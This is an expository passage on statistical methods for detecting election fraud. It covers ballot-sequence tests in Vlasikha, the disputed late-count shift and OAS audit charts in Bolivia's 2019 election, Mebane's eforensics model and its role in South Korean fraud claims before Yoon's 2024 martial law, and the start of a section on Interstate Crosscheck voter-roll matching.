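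*Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics* (Podlazov and Makarov, 2025) describes in detail how fraud worked in the September 2024 municipal elections in Vlasikha, a closed town near Moscow that houses the headquarters of Russia's missile forces. The previous section mentioned these elections as a case where statistics and recorded evidence largely agreed. Voting lasted three days. Each evening, officials at each of the nine polling stations sealed the day's ballots in a numbered security bag and locked it in a safe. Photographs show that somebody had tampered with at least 11 of the 18 bags. At one station, a duplicate bag with the same serial number had replaced the original. Podlazov and Makarov conclude that people entered at night and exchanged the ballots, and that the presence of observers no longer hindered fraud as it had in earlier elections.

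The older tests could miss such a swap. Officials count the false ballots openly and correctly, so the last digits can be ordinary and the percentages need not be round. But a person who fills in a hundred false ballots the same way leaves a stack of identical ballots. Officials in Vlasikha read the ballots aloud one at a time while observers recorded them, which let Podlazov and Makarov test whether the order of the votes was plausible.

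Their first test uses the longest unbroken run. If a share p of the ballots at a station lacks a vote for some candidate, q = 1 − p is the share that has one, and n is the number of ballots, then the probability of a run of at least s ballots without such a vote is at most

[1 + q(n − s)] × pˢ

At station 219, 114 of 355 ballots had a vote for a Communist candidate named Razina, but at one point 130 ballots in a row had none. The formula gives a probability of about 1 in 10²⁰ for such a run. Correcting for the 11 candidates and two kinds of run raises this to about 2 in 10¹⁹. Most of the ballots in the run came from the bag that somebody had replaced.

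The second test counts how often the sequence switches between votes for a candidate and other ballots. It can still work after officials have partly shuffled a false stack. For one candidate at station 220, a random order would give about 173 separate runs, but the recorded sequence has 68.

At five of the nine stations, at least one of the tests gave a probability below one in a billion. Falsifiers at the other four took more trouble. Some commissions heaped the ballots on a table and stirred them, which is legal. Some of the false stacks contained a few random ballots, probably as a disguise. Station 217 passed both tests, and Podlazov and Makarov detected the fraud there only when they treated a vote for all five leading candidates as a single event. Station 212 passed that version too, and they needed another because somebody had apparently also marked false ballots for an unpopular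 sixth candidate.

Redesigning a test until it flags a station would normally make false alarms likely. It is more acceptable here because photographs had already shown tampering at both stations, and because the one station with no sign of tampering passed the redesigned tests. The second test had originally come close to a false alarm at that station, with a probability of 0.6%, perhaps because the ballots of people who voted together had stayed together. Podlazov and Makarov preferred a much stricter threshold for certainty, one in a billion. The photographs are all the more important because the two men were not neutral. Makarov sat on the town's election commission, and most of the people who collected the evidence were Communist candidates.

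Podlazov and Makarov write that any rigorous test "relies on an idea of how the fraud is carried out", and that a falsifier who knows the idea can pass the test "with relatively little effort". They think most falsifiers don't bother because they expect no punishment.

Events in Vlasikha support that view. Every polling station had a camera that filmed the room and the safe around the clock, so the recordings could have shown whether anybody entered at night. The authorities refused all requests to see the recordings and eventually destroyed them. At one station, police seized used security bags as evidence, and the bags were later thrown away "as garbage" without being examined. The courts declined to hear witnesses or request the purchase records for the bags, and an appeal court ruled the statistical inferences and the photographs inadmissible.

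## Bolivia 2019 and the late-counted votes

Strong evidence of fraud in Vlasikha changed nothing, but a much weaker statistical argument helped bring down Bolivia's president within three weeks of the 2019 election. Evo Morales's lead grew late in the count until it was just large enough to win without a runoff, and international observers called the change hard to explain. The late change has an ordinary explanation, and two of the charts that seemed to rule this out contained errors. This doesn't settle whether the election was clean, because the observers also reported problems unrelated to the timing of the votes.

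### The count

Morales, a left-wing president first elected in 2005, was a disputed candidate from the start. Voters had refused to lift the constitution's term limits in a 2016 referendum, but the authorities let him stand anyway on the grounds that the limits violated his rights. Crisis Group's *Bolivia Faces New Polls in Shadow of Fraud Row* (2020) describes how this decision destroyed many Bolivians' trust in the electoral tribunal. To win the 20 October election without a run-off, a candidate needed more than half the vote, or at least 40% and a ten-point lead. Polls put Morales ahead of his main rival, Carlos Mesa, but not clearly by ten points.

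*Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez 2022) describes Bolivia's two separate counts. Both used the tally sheets that poll workers filled in by hand at 34,555 voting booths. For the quick count, an operator at each polling place typed in the totals from each sheet and sent them with a photograph of it through a phone app. This step was called transmission. In the next step, verification, staff at a central office retyped the totals from the photograph and added the sheet to the count if the two sets of totals matched. The official count was slower and used the paper sheets themselves, which had to reach one of nine regional offices.

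| Announcement | Count | Tally sheets included | Morales's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October, evening | Quick | about 84% | 7.87 points |
| 21 October, evening | Quick | about 95% | 10.15 points |
| 25 October | Official | all | 10.57 points |

The public heard almost nothing for nearly 24 hours between the first two announcements. The results website froze at 7:40 p.m. on election night. Staff continued verifying sheets until 8:07 p.m. and then stopped until the next day, while the booths kept transmitting. An election expert told Crisis Group that the tribunal gave "a variety of unconvincing answers" about the stoppage.

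The Organization of American States (OAS), a body of governments in the Americas, had 92 observers at the election. On the evening of 21 October its mission expressed concern at a "drastic and hard-to-explain change in the trend", in a statement that MercoPress (2019) published. The mission's head, Manuel González, told reporters that the early figures had "clearly indicated a second round", according to Reuters' *'Inexplicable'*. An OAS official later told Crisis Group that the mission had relied partly on its own sample of results, which agreed with those of two local organisations.

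The next day, the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a left-leaning think tank in Washington and a persistent critic of the OAS, asked the OAS to retract the statement. In November, CEPR published *What Happened in Bolivia's 2019 Vote Count?* (2019), which argued that the first 84% of the count was consistent with a final lead of more than ten points.

### How an honest lead can grow late

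In interpreting the early figures, González assumed that the remaining sheets would resemble the ones already in. That assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose 75,000 people vote in towns, where candidate A leads by 4 points, and 25,000 vote in villages, where A leads by 30. Village results tend to arrive late, and if they all arrive after the town results, A's lead grows from 4 points to 10.5.

| | Town votes | Village votes | A's lead |
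|---|---|---|---|
| First 84,000 counted | 72,000 | 12,000 | 6,480 votes (7.7 points) |
| Last 16,000 counted | 3,000 | 13,000 | 4,020 votes (25.1 points) |
| Total | 75,000 | 25,000 | 10,500 votes (10.5 points) |

A's lead crosses the ten-point line even though nobody has altered a vote and A has not become more popular in any town or village during the count. Similarly, for Morales's lead in Bolivia to grow from 7.87 points with 84% of the votes counted to 10.57 points, he had to lead by about 25 points among the remaining votes.

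Idrobo and colleagues found that Morales was on course to win by the ten points he needed to avoid a runoff. His average lead in newly transmitted sheets rose through most of the evening, from near zero to about 40 points, and the rise was well under way before the website froze. They explain it by slower reporting from booths where voters had less schooling, since less-educated Bolivians were also more likely to support Morales. The authorities choose poll workers at random from the voters registered at each booth, so the poll workers at these booths also tend to have less schooling and are likely to take slightly longer to check names, count ballots and fill in the sheet. Even a short delay could change a booth's place in the reporting order, because 97% of booths reported between 4:30 and 9 p.m. At the busiest time, ten extra minutes moved a booth from the 36th percentile of that order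 to the 46th.

They tested this by measuring how much of the trend remained after controlling for differences between places. Morales's lead grew by 7.4 points for every 45 minutes of transmission time. Controlling for whether a booth was in the eastern lowlands, where he was less popular, cut the figure to 4.3. Adding crude measures of education and rurality reduced it to 3.7, and adding each polling place's vote in the 2016 referendum reduced it to 1.9. It fell to 0.8 after they also controlled for differences between Bolivia's nine departments. Most of the trend therefore reflects which places reported late. However, this method could partly miss fraud by officials who padded the vote in places that already favoured Morales, because the controls would absorb some of the resulting pattern.

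John Curiel and Jack Williams, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They used only votes verified before the stoppage to predict the rest, and found that Morales could expect to finish more than ten points ahead. CEPR had commissioned their work, and the SSRN page for the study by Idrobo and colleagues lists CEPR among Rodríguez's affiliations. These ties are a reason to check the results of both studies, and an analyst for the Journal of Politics replicated those of Idrobo and colleagues.

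### The charts in the OAS audit

As protests spread, Morales's government agreed to an audit, and the OAS's *Electoral integrity analysis* (2019) gave preliminary findings on 10 November. One chart showed Morales's vote share jumping between the last sheets verified before the overnight stoppage and the first verified after it. The jump made it look as if somebody had interfered with the system during the night.

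The jump was real, but the way staff verified sheets made it predictable. The system gave them photographs of the sheets at random from those awaiting verification. While staff kept up with incoming photographs, few were waiting, so they verified sheets roughly in the order they arrived. After the stoppage, staff drew from a large backlog that included the last sheets to arrive.

Idrobo and colleagues illustrate this with 100 sheets on which the incumbent's share rises by half a point each time, starting at 10%. Staff verify the first 50 in order, pause, and then take the other 50 at random. The 50th sheet has a share of 34.5%. The next one comes from anywhere in the second half, so its expected share is about 47%, and the chart shows a jump of more than 12 points in a perfectly smooth trend. (The paper gives the two shares as 25% and 42.5%, an arithmetic slip that does not affect the argument.)

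For its final report in December, the OAS used an outside analyst, the political scientist Irfan Nooruddin. The new chart put the dividing line at 95% of the sheets in the quick count, a few minutes before the stoppage at 95.6%. Nothing is known to have happened at the 95% point, which the report itself called arbitrary. The report still attributed Morales's outright victory to a "massive and unexplainable surge in the final 5% of the vote count".

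This time the jump came from the chart's smoothing method, local constant regression, which estimates the trend at each point by averaging the data around it. At the edge of the data, all the neighbouring points are on one side. Suppose Morales's share rises by one point with each 1% of the count and stands at 50% at the dividing line. An average of the 4% of sheets just before the line gives 48%, and an average of the 4% just after it gives 52%. The chart would then show a four-point jump even though the share rose steadily. Local linear regression avoids most of this error by fitting a sloping line instead of a flat average. When Idrobo and colleagues made that single change, the jump disappeared.

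They also ran a formal test, a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden break at a threshold. The analyst fits one line to the data just below the threshold and another to the data just above it, then measures the gap between the lines at the threshold. If a rule or event affects only the cases on one side, and nothing else changes at the threshold, the gap measures its effect. At the 95% line, the estimated gap in Morales's vote share was 2.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.4 to 7.3. At the moment the website froze, it was −1.8 points. Neither gap differs significantly from zero.

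The test removes the OAS's evidence of a surge, but that interval is too wide to rule out a decisive change. If Morales had gained 7.3 points at Mesa's expense across the last 5% of the count, his national lead would have grown by about 0.7 points, and he cleared the ten-point line by only 0.57.

The chart also omitted 4.4% of all tally sheets, about 1,500, which staff had never verified in the quick count because of poor phone coverage, illegible writing and other problems. The report's text said its analysis included these sheets as late-reporting. If placed at the end, their votes would make up 82% of the last 5%. When Idrobo and colleagues put them back, the jump disappeared again. Nooruddin replied that the report had never claimed to include them in that chart.

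Another chart ordered sheets by when they entered the official count and showed a "striking upward trend" at the end. Once the OAS's data were public, CEPR's David Rosnick found that the trend came from a sorting error. The software had sorted the times alphabetically, which put 7:01 p.m. straight after 7:01 a.m., and the trend disappeared when the times were put in the correct order.

Nooruddin defended his conclusions in Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* (2020). He accepted that late booths might be in Morales's strongholds, but thought the size of the shift implausible. In the last 5% of the count, Morales gained 167,000 votes and Mesa 50,000. In the department of Chuquisaca, Mesa's average lead of 12 points turned into a 44-point lead for Morales. The national figures imply that Morales led by roughly 40 points among the last votes, which is about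 the lead the steady trend had reached by the end of election night. Departments contain both cities and remote villages, so a late swing within one can have the same cause as the national swing.

### Escobari and Hoover's case for fraud

The economists Diego Escobari and Gary Hoover have made the most sustained statistical case that fraud occurred. They developed it in working papers, including *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2020), and published a version in the journal World Development in 2024. Idrobo and colleagues answered that version in *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (2024).

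Escobari and Hoover's main method, difference-in-differences, compares a change in one group with the change in another that did not receive the treatment. Here the treatment is the supposed fraud during the blackout, and the comparison is the 2016 referendum, whose result nobody contested:

effect = (late 2019 − early 2019) − (late 2016 − early 2016)

"Late" booths are those that staff verified after results stopped appearing. Subtracting the 2016 change is meant to remove late booths' usual tendency to favour Morales. The method depends on parallel trends, the assumption that without fraud the change would have been the same in both elections.

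Escobari and Hoover's own graph shows that Morales's 2019 share started well below his 2016 share and drew closer to it throughout the evening, including before the blackout. Suppose the gap shrinks steadily from 8 points at the start of the count to 3 at the end, passing 4 when 80% of the sheets are in. It averages 6 points before that mark and 3.5 after it, so the formula gives an effect of 2.5 points even though nothing happened at the mark. CEPR's *The Grand Switcheroo* makes the same objection, arguing that the estimate almost entirely measures the error in assuming a constant gap.

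Escobari and Hoover anticipate this problem and let each election have its own straight-line trend. Morales's lead in the late booths was still 1.06 points higher than expected. Idrobo and colleagues answer that there is no reason for honest trends to be straight lines. Escobari and Hoover also treat the steeper trend in 2019 as a sign of fraud in itself, on the theory that falsifying a tally sheet takes time. They estimate that the steeper trend added 2.88 points to Morales's lead, which would have been decisive. But the trend would also steepen if the political divide between town and country, or between more and less educated voters, had widened since 2016.

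Geography can't explain why late booths favoured Morales slightly more than earlier booths in the same polling place. Idrobo and colleagues point out that Bolivia assigns voters to booths alphabetically. Among people with common surnames, 33% of those whose names begin with C have indigenous surnames, compared with 1.4% of those whose names begin with R or S. Voters at neighbouring booths can therefore differ in ethnicity, schooling and politics. Escobari and Hoover used the names of about 205,000 poll workers to confirm that initials predict the vote, but report that the trend remains after they control for initials. Idrobo and colleagues respond that an initial is only a rough guide to a booth's voters. They leave to future research another possible explanation, that poll workers loyal to Morales spent time invalidating opposition ballots.

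Escobari and Hoover's remaining evidence is a regression discontinuity at the point where 95% of sheets had been transmitted. Morales's lead jumps there by 10.9 to 14.4 points, depending on the settings. The settings affect the conclusion because a jump of 13.9 points across the last 5% of booths comes to 0.69 points nationally, enough to have changed the outcome, while a jump of 10.9 points comes to 0.54, just too little.

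Idrobo and colleagues agree that this jump exists but object to the threshold. In a valid design, an outside rule or event sets the cutoff, whereas here the researchers chose it. Escobari and Hoover suggest that poll workers across the country falsified results separately and happened to send them at about the same time, but that doesn't explain why the break comes at 95% rather than 91%. Rosnick and a colleague also found that the 2016 vote jumps at the same point. Since Escobari and Hoover treat 2016 as a clean election, the earlier jump suggests that different kinds of places fall on either side of the cutoff.

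The disagreement has been hard to settle because, according to Idrobo and colleagues, Escobari and Hoover declined to share their code or final data set. Rosnick (2022) applied Escobari and Hoover's earlier methods to artificial data without any fraud and reports that they detected fraud anyway. In another analysis, CEPR found that such tests can also miss fraud if it is uniform within the polling places that reported late.

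Mebane (2019) applied the fraud model described in the first section, which does not use the order of the count. He estimated that about 22,500 of Morales's votes were fraudulent and concluded that they were not decisive. The model can classify strategic voting as fraud, so the estimate does not prove that cheating occurred.

### Problems that do not depend on the trend

The errors in the OAS audit's charts do not affect the other evidence of problems with the election. The auditors reported an unauthorised server, forged signatures, altered tally sheets and poor custody of voting materials. Ethical Hacking, the company the tribunal had hired to oversee the system, also reported that an outside server had rerouted quick-count results. European Union experts described faulty electoral rolls and widespread misuse of state resources for Morales's campaign.

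Escobari and Hoover cite another analyst's review of 1,004 photographs of sheets that never entered the quick count. It found arithmetic errors on 40% of them and more valid votes than registered voters on 12%. Staff had excluded some of the sheets because something was wrong with them, so these alarming rates are little evidence about the other 95% of sheets.

Analysts disagree about what the irregularities prove. CEPR's *Observing the Observers* accepts that the auditors identified many real problems, but finds no evidence that these changed the outcome or were part of an attempt to do so. It suggests that mistakes by the election's technology contractor could explain the rerouting. Crisis Group judged in July 2020 that it was hard to tell deliberate fraud from "a welter of irregularities with no conspiracy behind them". Bolivian prosecutors, with help from foreign experts, later concluded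 that a series of technical errors had caused the stoppage. Morales's party was back in power by then, which limited how persuasive the finding could be to his opponents.

### Late shifts as an indicator

A late shift is a poor indicator of fraud because honest counts produce shifts of many sizes and in either direction. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, Fernando Haddad won 27% of the first 93% of votes and over 43% of the rest. In Peru's 2021 run-off, the count moved left as rural votes arrived, then right at the end, when ballots from abroad came in by diplomatic pouch. If such shifts are about as common in honest elections as in fraudulent ones, their likelihood ratio is close to one.

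A shift in the late count is informative only if it is larger than the places still to report could account for and has been calculated correctly. The OAS had already had trouble with such a calculation in Honduras in 2017, when it called for a new election partly because the opposition's lead seemed to collapse in the same way in every department. Idrobo and colleagues found that the curves in the charts in Nooruddin's analysis were identical. The national trend appears to have been printed 19 times, with only the time stamps changed.

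### Resignation, deaths and prosecutions

Some protests began during the blackout, before the OAS issued its statement, but the statement gave protesters a respected source to cite. Luis Fernando Camacho, a right-wing leader in the city of Santa Cruz, said the observers' concerns reinforced his decision to call a general strike. Protesters burned down electoral offices. Crisis Group concluded that the OAS's stance on fraud "played an outsized role in the crisis".

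When the preliminary audit came out on 10 November, Morales rejected the accusation of fraud but agreed to a new election. Within hours the head of the armed forces publicly suggested he step down. Morales resigned and fled to Mexico. Also on 10 November, the European Union's foreign policy chief endorsed the audit's call for a new vote. Luis Almagro, the secretary general of the OAS, said the real coup had been Morales's electoral fraud. Crisis Group said at the time that Morales had reportedly permitted or orchestrated "a sophisticated scheme of rigging", and later traced that statement to the OAS's claims.

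Jeanine Áñez, a little-known conservative senator, became interim president. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights counted 36 deaths in the unrest, at least 18 of them in clashes between security forces and Morales's supporters at Sacaba and Senkata. The anthropologist Carwil Bjork-James separately counted 35 deaths, 31 of them after Morales had left. The interim authorities opened a criminal case against Morales for fraud and charged dozens of his former officials and allies with corruption, sedition and other offences. In 2022 a court sentenced Áñez to ten years in prison over the way she had taken office, but Bolivia's supreme court annulled the sentence in November 2025.

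The OAS did not withdraw its claims. In June 2020 it accused its academic critics of "profound ignorance", and Crisis Group noted that the OAS had not publicly answered their specific points. That October, Morales's former economy minister, Luis Arce, won the new election in the first round with 55.1% of the vote. His victory showed that Morales's party had broad support, but it could not settle what had happened a year earlier, because the party had a different candidate and was running against an unpopular interim government. Morales's supporters still describe his removal as a coup that began with a false accusation, while many of his opponents believe that he rigged the vote to avoid a run-off he would have lost.

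## South Korea's election-fraud claims and the 2024 martial law decree

Mebane's fraud model played only a small part in the dispute over Bolivia, but it made him well known in South Korea. Two weeks after the parliamentary election of April 2020, he published a working paper estimating that a significant share of the winning party's votes might be fraudulent. Defeated conservatives presented it as proof of a stolen election. The Supreme Court later found no evidence of misconduct, and tests of the model suggest that it reports fraud in honest elections too. Claims of fraud persisted, and President Yoon Suk Yeol cited them as one of his reasons for declaring martial law in December 2024, though nobody has shown that Mebane's paper influenced his decision.

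### How eforensics estimates fraud

Mebane's model, eforensics, uses three numbers from each voting unit, such as a polling station: how many people could vote, how many did, and how many chose the leading candidate. It treats each unit as having no fraud, incremental fraud or extreme fraud. In a unit without fraud, turnout and the leader's share should be close to what the model predicts for units of that kind. In the other two classes, the leader's total includes votes that Mebane calls "manufactured" if they should have been abstentions and "stolen" if they should have gone to other candidates. Incremental fraud converts a limited part of the abstentions and opposing votes into votes for the leader, and extreme fraud converts most of them.

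Suppose a unit has N eligible voters, honest turnout would be t, and the leader's honest share of the vote would be v. If fraud turns a fraction m of the abstentions and a fraction s of the opposing votes into votes for the leader, the official return will show

leader's votes = N × [tv + m(1 − t) + st(1 − v)]

Suppose there are 1,000 eligible voters, turnout is 60% and the vote is evenly split. Without fraud, the leader gets 300 votes. If m is 25% and s is 20%, the leader also gets 100 votes manufactured from the 400 nonvoters and 60 stolen from the opposition's 300. Reported turnout is then 70%, and the leader has 460 votes, about 66% of the total.

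An analyst sees only the return, and a single unit's return isn't enough to work out t, v, m and s. The model therefore uses all the units together to find the sizes of the three classes, and the typical values within each, that best fit the returns. It then estimates which class each unit belongs to and how many of its votes are fraudulent, and adds up the results. The method is Bayesian, so each estimate comes with a range of plausible values.

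Honest politics can change the numbers in the same way. If the leader's campaign persuades 100 people to vote who would have stayed at home, and 60 opponents to switch sides, the return will again show 70% turnout and 460 votes. Strategic voting has a similar effect when supporters of a hopeless candidate move to the leader, because the model can count their votes as stolen. The model can also go wrong when one group of voters differs from the rest. If a neighbourhood is unusually loyal to the leader and unusually keen to vote, its units form a separate cluster, and the model has no class for units that are honest but different. The analyst can allow for some differences, such as those between counties, but the model may classify any difference left out as fraud.

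Mebane accepts much of this. In the University of Michigan's *What Does a Crooked Election Look Like?*, he warns that normal politics can produce many of the patterns that look irregular, and that "you can't tell why" a pattern is unusual. He still calls the model's output "frauds". Walker and Huseman (2026) report in *His model was built to detect voter fraud* that he defines frauds as malevolent distortions of voters' intentions, even if nobody did anything malicious or improper. Michael Alvarez, a political scientist at the California Institute of Technology, told them that "no one else thinks that's what the word fraud means".

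### The 2020 working paper

In the election of 15 April 2020, the governing Democratic Party and its satellite party won 180 of the 300 seats, and the conservative alliance won 103. The Dissolve's *What They Said on the 2020 Legislative Election* calls this the conservatives' worst defeat in decades and notes that early turnout reached a record 26.7%. According to campaigners' figures, Democratic candidates took about 56% of the early vote but only 46% of the election-day vote, when the two main parties were almost level. The fraud allegations came to centre on this gap.

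Mebane published the first version of his paper on 29 April and revised it on 9 and 13 May. He doesn't speak Korean and did not check his understanding of the system with local election officials. Votebeat's *A warning from Korea* (2026) reports that he got his data from an anonymous email user, whom he called a "secret person", and wrote at the time that about 100,000 votes and one constituency seemed to be missing. The 13 May version used corrected data for 18,801 voting units in all 253 constituencies.

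The model lets fraud benefit only one candidate in each unit, so Mebane ran it twice. He first assumed that any fraud helped the Democratic candidate, then that it helped whoever was leading in the constituency.

| | Fraud helps Democrats | Fraud helps local leader |
|---|---|---|
| Units classed as fraudulent | 1,207 | 1,253 |
| Manufactured votes | 1,056,462 | 961,296 |
| Stolen votes | 361,617 | 272,921 |
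| All fraudulent votes | 1,418,079 | 1,234,217 |
| Share of the favoured candidates' votes | 9.9% | 7.7% |

The two runs gave similar totals, but only 446 units looked fraudulent in both, so most units that looked fraudulent under one assumption did not under the other.

Even at face value, the estimates did not show that fraud had decided who controlled parliament. In the second run, the estimated number of fraudulent votes was large enough to change the winner in 22 constituencies. The Democrats had won 15 of these and the main conservative party the other seven. If the Democrats had lost all 15, they and their satellite party would still have held 165 seats, a clear majority.

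In the first run, 1,096 of the 1,207 suspicious units were early-voting units. The model flagged 28.7% of all early-voting units but only 0.7% of ordinary election-day polling stations. A likely reason is that Mebane's data counted only people who had voted early as eligible voters in the early-voting units, so turnout there was close to 100% by definition. Mebane noticed this and adjusted the model to allow for higher turnout in these units. But in the constituency he used as an example, the model still predicted early-voting turnout of only about 87%, compared with 67% on election day. It could attribute the remaining gap to votes manufactured from abstentions, although the figures for these units did not include people who abstained.

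Mebane cautioned that the model's "frauds" might not result from bad actions, that something benign might set the early-voting units apart, and that there might be no fraud at all. He wrote that the statistics alone "cannot stand as definitive evidence about what happened in the election" and recommended checking the paper ballots and counting them by hand.

He nevertheless concluded that his results taken together "strongly suggest" fraudulent manipulation. He relied partly on digit and percentage tests, which he ran separately in each constituency at the 5% level without correcting for the number of tests. With 253 constituencies, each test would raise about 13 false alarms in an honest election. He also found too few percentages ending in 0 or 5, the reverse of the Russian pattern, and took this as a sign of artificial data. Treating both too many and too few round percentages as suspicious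 makes a false alarm more likely.

### Replies and tests of the model

Yoo Kyung-jun, a newly elected conservative and former head of the national statistics office, was an early critic. He argued that Mebane had probably miscalculated because he misunderstood the Korean electoral system, according to Lee, in *Former Statistics Korea Chief Yuk Kyung-jun*. Yoo also said that the public's suspicions should not be dismissed as conspiracy theories. Korean academics also told Votebeat that Mebane had misunderstood how the country reports its results.

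The simplest innocent explanation for the early-vote gap is that people choose when to vote, so early voters are not a random sample of the electorate. Kim studies four national elections between 2020 and 2025 in *Demography, Early Voting, and Election Integrity in South Korea* and notes that early votes consistently favoured the Democrats more than election-day votes did. A lasting difference between the two groups of voters would produce such a gap. The conservative Yoon won the presidency in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the same fraud happened in every election. The allegations may have widened the gap, since conservatives who distrust early voting have a reason to wait for election day.

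The same researcher later tested eforensics itself in *Fraud Detection Without Specificity* (Kim 2026), running it 228 times on Korean elections since 2002 and on artificial elections that copied their turnout and vote shares but contained no fraud. In the fraud-free elections, the model classed 5% to 31% of units and up to 8.7 million votes as fraudulent. Across 58 comparisons, its estimates for the real elections and their fraud-free copies had a correlation of 0.98.

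That correlation is weaker evidence against the model than it appears, because a copy of a rigged election would reproduce some of the pattern left by the rigging. The results for older elections are stronger evidence. The model's largest estimates of fraud were for presidential elections between 2002 and 2012, before South Korea had early voting, and they exceeded its estimate for 2020. The model also found fraud when Kim reversed it to assume that the conservatives had benefited.

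Alvarez and two other political scientists, Justin Grimmer and Marc Meredith, ran a similar test for the United States. On simulated data without fraud, the model estimated about as much fraud as Mebane had estimated for Pennsylvania in the 2024 presidential election, where his main estimate exceeded Donald Trump's winning margin. Mebane told Walker and Huseman that this was "no surprise", because a simulation without intentional fraud can still contain the effects of mobilisation or strategic voting. He thereby conceded that a high estimate can't distinguish fraud from an energetic campaign. An activist group, the Election Truth Alliance, used the Pennsylvania estimate for fundraising and in a lawsuit, although Mebane had written seven pages into the paper that "maybe most or almost all" of the votes in one of the model's categories were false positives.

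Mebane prefers to check the model against court decisions, as he did for Uganda. In France's 2017 parliamentary election, the model's estimates were also higher in districts where the Constitutional Council annulled the result. But a model can rank the worst districts correctly and still report fraud where there is none. Kirill Kalinin, a former student of Mebane's, said such methods work "well on autocracies. I'm not so sure about democracies." The base-rate problem is one reason to share his doubt, because it is worse where fraud is rare.

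### The campaign, the lawsuits and the recounts

Fraud allegations predated Mebane's paper, which mentions them in its opening lines, so a column in The Korea Times (2020) overstated the paper's role when it said his analysis had triggered the controversy. But the paper gave the claims a foreign expert's authority. On 10 May, Min Kyung-wook, a conservative lawmaker who had lost his seat, wrote on Facebook that a world-renowned authority had reconfirmed suspicions of manipulation. The Korean summary he shared, quoted by Asia Economy, described the anomalies as too extreme for natural causes or strategic voting to explain. Mebane called the role of strategic behaviour an open question in the version of the paper he published three days later.

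Mebane's term "frauds" changed somewhat in meaning when it was translated. The political scientist Inbok Rhee told Votebeat that the Korean words used for it strongly imply deliberate wrongdoing. Politicians and online commentators spread the fraud claim, and according to an article in Social Science Space, the media played a critical role in amplifying the flawed analysis. CPAC Korea, a conservative campaign group, promoted a theory of "digital gerrymandering" that cited Mebane's work. In *Does Exposure to Election Fraud Research Undermine Confidence in Elections?*, Kuk, Lee and Rhee later tested how academic fraud claims affect Korean voters' trust.

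Losing candidates and their supporters filed more than 100 lawsuits to annul results, and over 30,000 people signed a petition for a full recount. The Supreme Court, which hears such cases directly, recounted the paper ballots in several constituencies, the kind of check Mebane had recommended. In Min's constituency, the 2021 recount changed the totals slightly but not the winner. Min also alleged forgery, and a recount can't always detect false ballots added before the count. The court rejected his lawsuit in July 2022. Votebeat reports that the court's investigation found no evidence of misconduct.

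Election officials also made the count easier to check. They counted ballots by hand in the 2024 parliamentary election, partly in response to the fraud claims. The National Election Commission's *주요 부정선거 의혹에 대한 설명자료* (2025), a leaflet answering the main allegations, lists other changes made before the 2025 presidential election. Early ballots carried ordinary barcodes instead of the QR codes that campaigners had complained about, and the public could watch stored ballot boxes on monitors around the clock.

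By then the claims no longer depended on the 2020 election. Before the March 2022 presidential election, Friedhoff predicted in *Election Fraud Narrative Underway in South Korean Race* that if Yoon lost, conspiracy theorists would cite polls that had shown him with a large lead. Yoon won, but the conservatives lost heavily in the 2024 parliamentary election, and his supporters again alleged fraud. Kim Geun-sik, a conservative who had lost by about two percentage points, called the claims nonsense. In Asia Economy's *Kim Geun-sik "If it's rigged election, I'm the most aggrieved*, he asked why people believed them when he, with more reason than most to complain, did not.

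### What Yoon cited and what the courts found

Yoon declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Soldiers went to the National Assembly and entered the election commission's offices, where they sought access to its servers. The decree ended about six hours later, after the Assembly voted against it.

Asia Economy's *Three Constitutional Court Justice Nominees on 'Election Fraud' Allegations* reports that Yoon gave fraud allegations as one of his reasons for declaring martial law. In a televised address on 12 December, he said that the election commission's computer systems were vulnerable to hacking and that he had told the defence minister to inspect them. A vulnerability makes interference possible but isn't evidence that it happened. Three Constitutional Court nominees awaiting confirmation hearings that month saw no proven evidence of fraud. Yoon has also maintained that he wanted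 to warn the opposition-controlled parliament, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026).

Neither of these explanations depends on eforensics. Votebeat describes how Korean politicians used Mebane's paper, but reports no connection between the paper and the decree. The paper may have had an indirect influence, since it lent early support to a belief that many of Yoon's supporters still held in 2024. This evidence doesn't show whether Yoon would have acted differently if Mebane had never written the paper.

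Prosecutors indicted Yoon for insurrection in January 2025, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office that April (Xinhua, *S. Korea's special counsel seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon*, 2026). On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison. The judges found that he had intended to paralyse the National Assembly (Connor, *South Korean court hands life sentence to ex-president Yoon*, 2026). A special counsel asked for the death penalty on appeal. The appeal court plans to rule on 26 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal*, 2026).

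Yoon's other cases have had mixed results. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in the first martial law case to reach it, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). In November it upheld his acquittal on a charge of lying in court about plans for a cabinet meeting before the decree, saying that suspicions alone cannot establish guilt. This was his first final acquittal, according to The Korea Times' *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case* (2026).

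The most recent ruling, on 4 December 2026, concerned drones that Yoon had ordered the military to fly into North Korea. The Korea Times (2026) reports in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* that an appeal court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23, but found that he had approved the flights to create the conditions for martial law. This finding suggests that Yoon was looking for a pretext before he declared it, although he may also have believed the fraud claims.

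## Matching US voter rolls against other records

Mebane's model estimated more than a million fraudulent votes in South Korea without identifying anyone who had cast one. Matching voter rolls against other records, by contrast, flags named people, so officials can look up a person's registration form, ask another agency for documents or write a letter. They can then find out how many flags were wrong, which analysts of vote totals can rarely do. In the United States, lists of suspected illegal voters have tended to shrink a great deal once somebody checked them.

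### Interstate Crosscheck

Kansas ran the Interstate Crosscheck programme to find people registered in more than one state. At its peak, more than two dozen states sent in their voter rolls. Kansas officials compared them and returned lists of registrations with the same first name, last name and date of birth. A match could mean that somebody had voted twice, that a voter had moved and left an old registration behind, which is legal, or that two different people shared a name and birth date.

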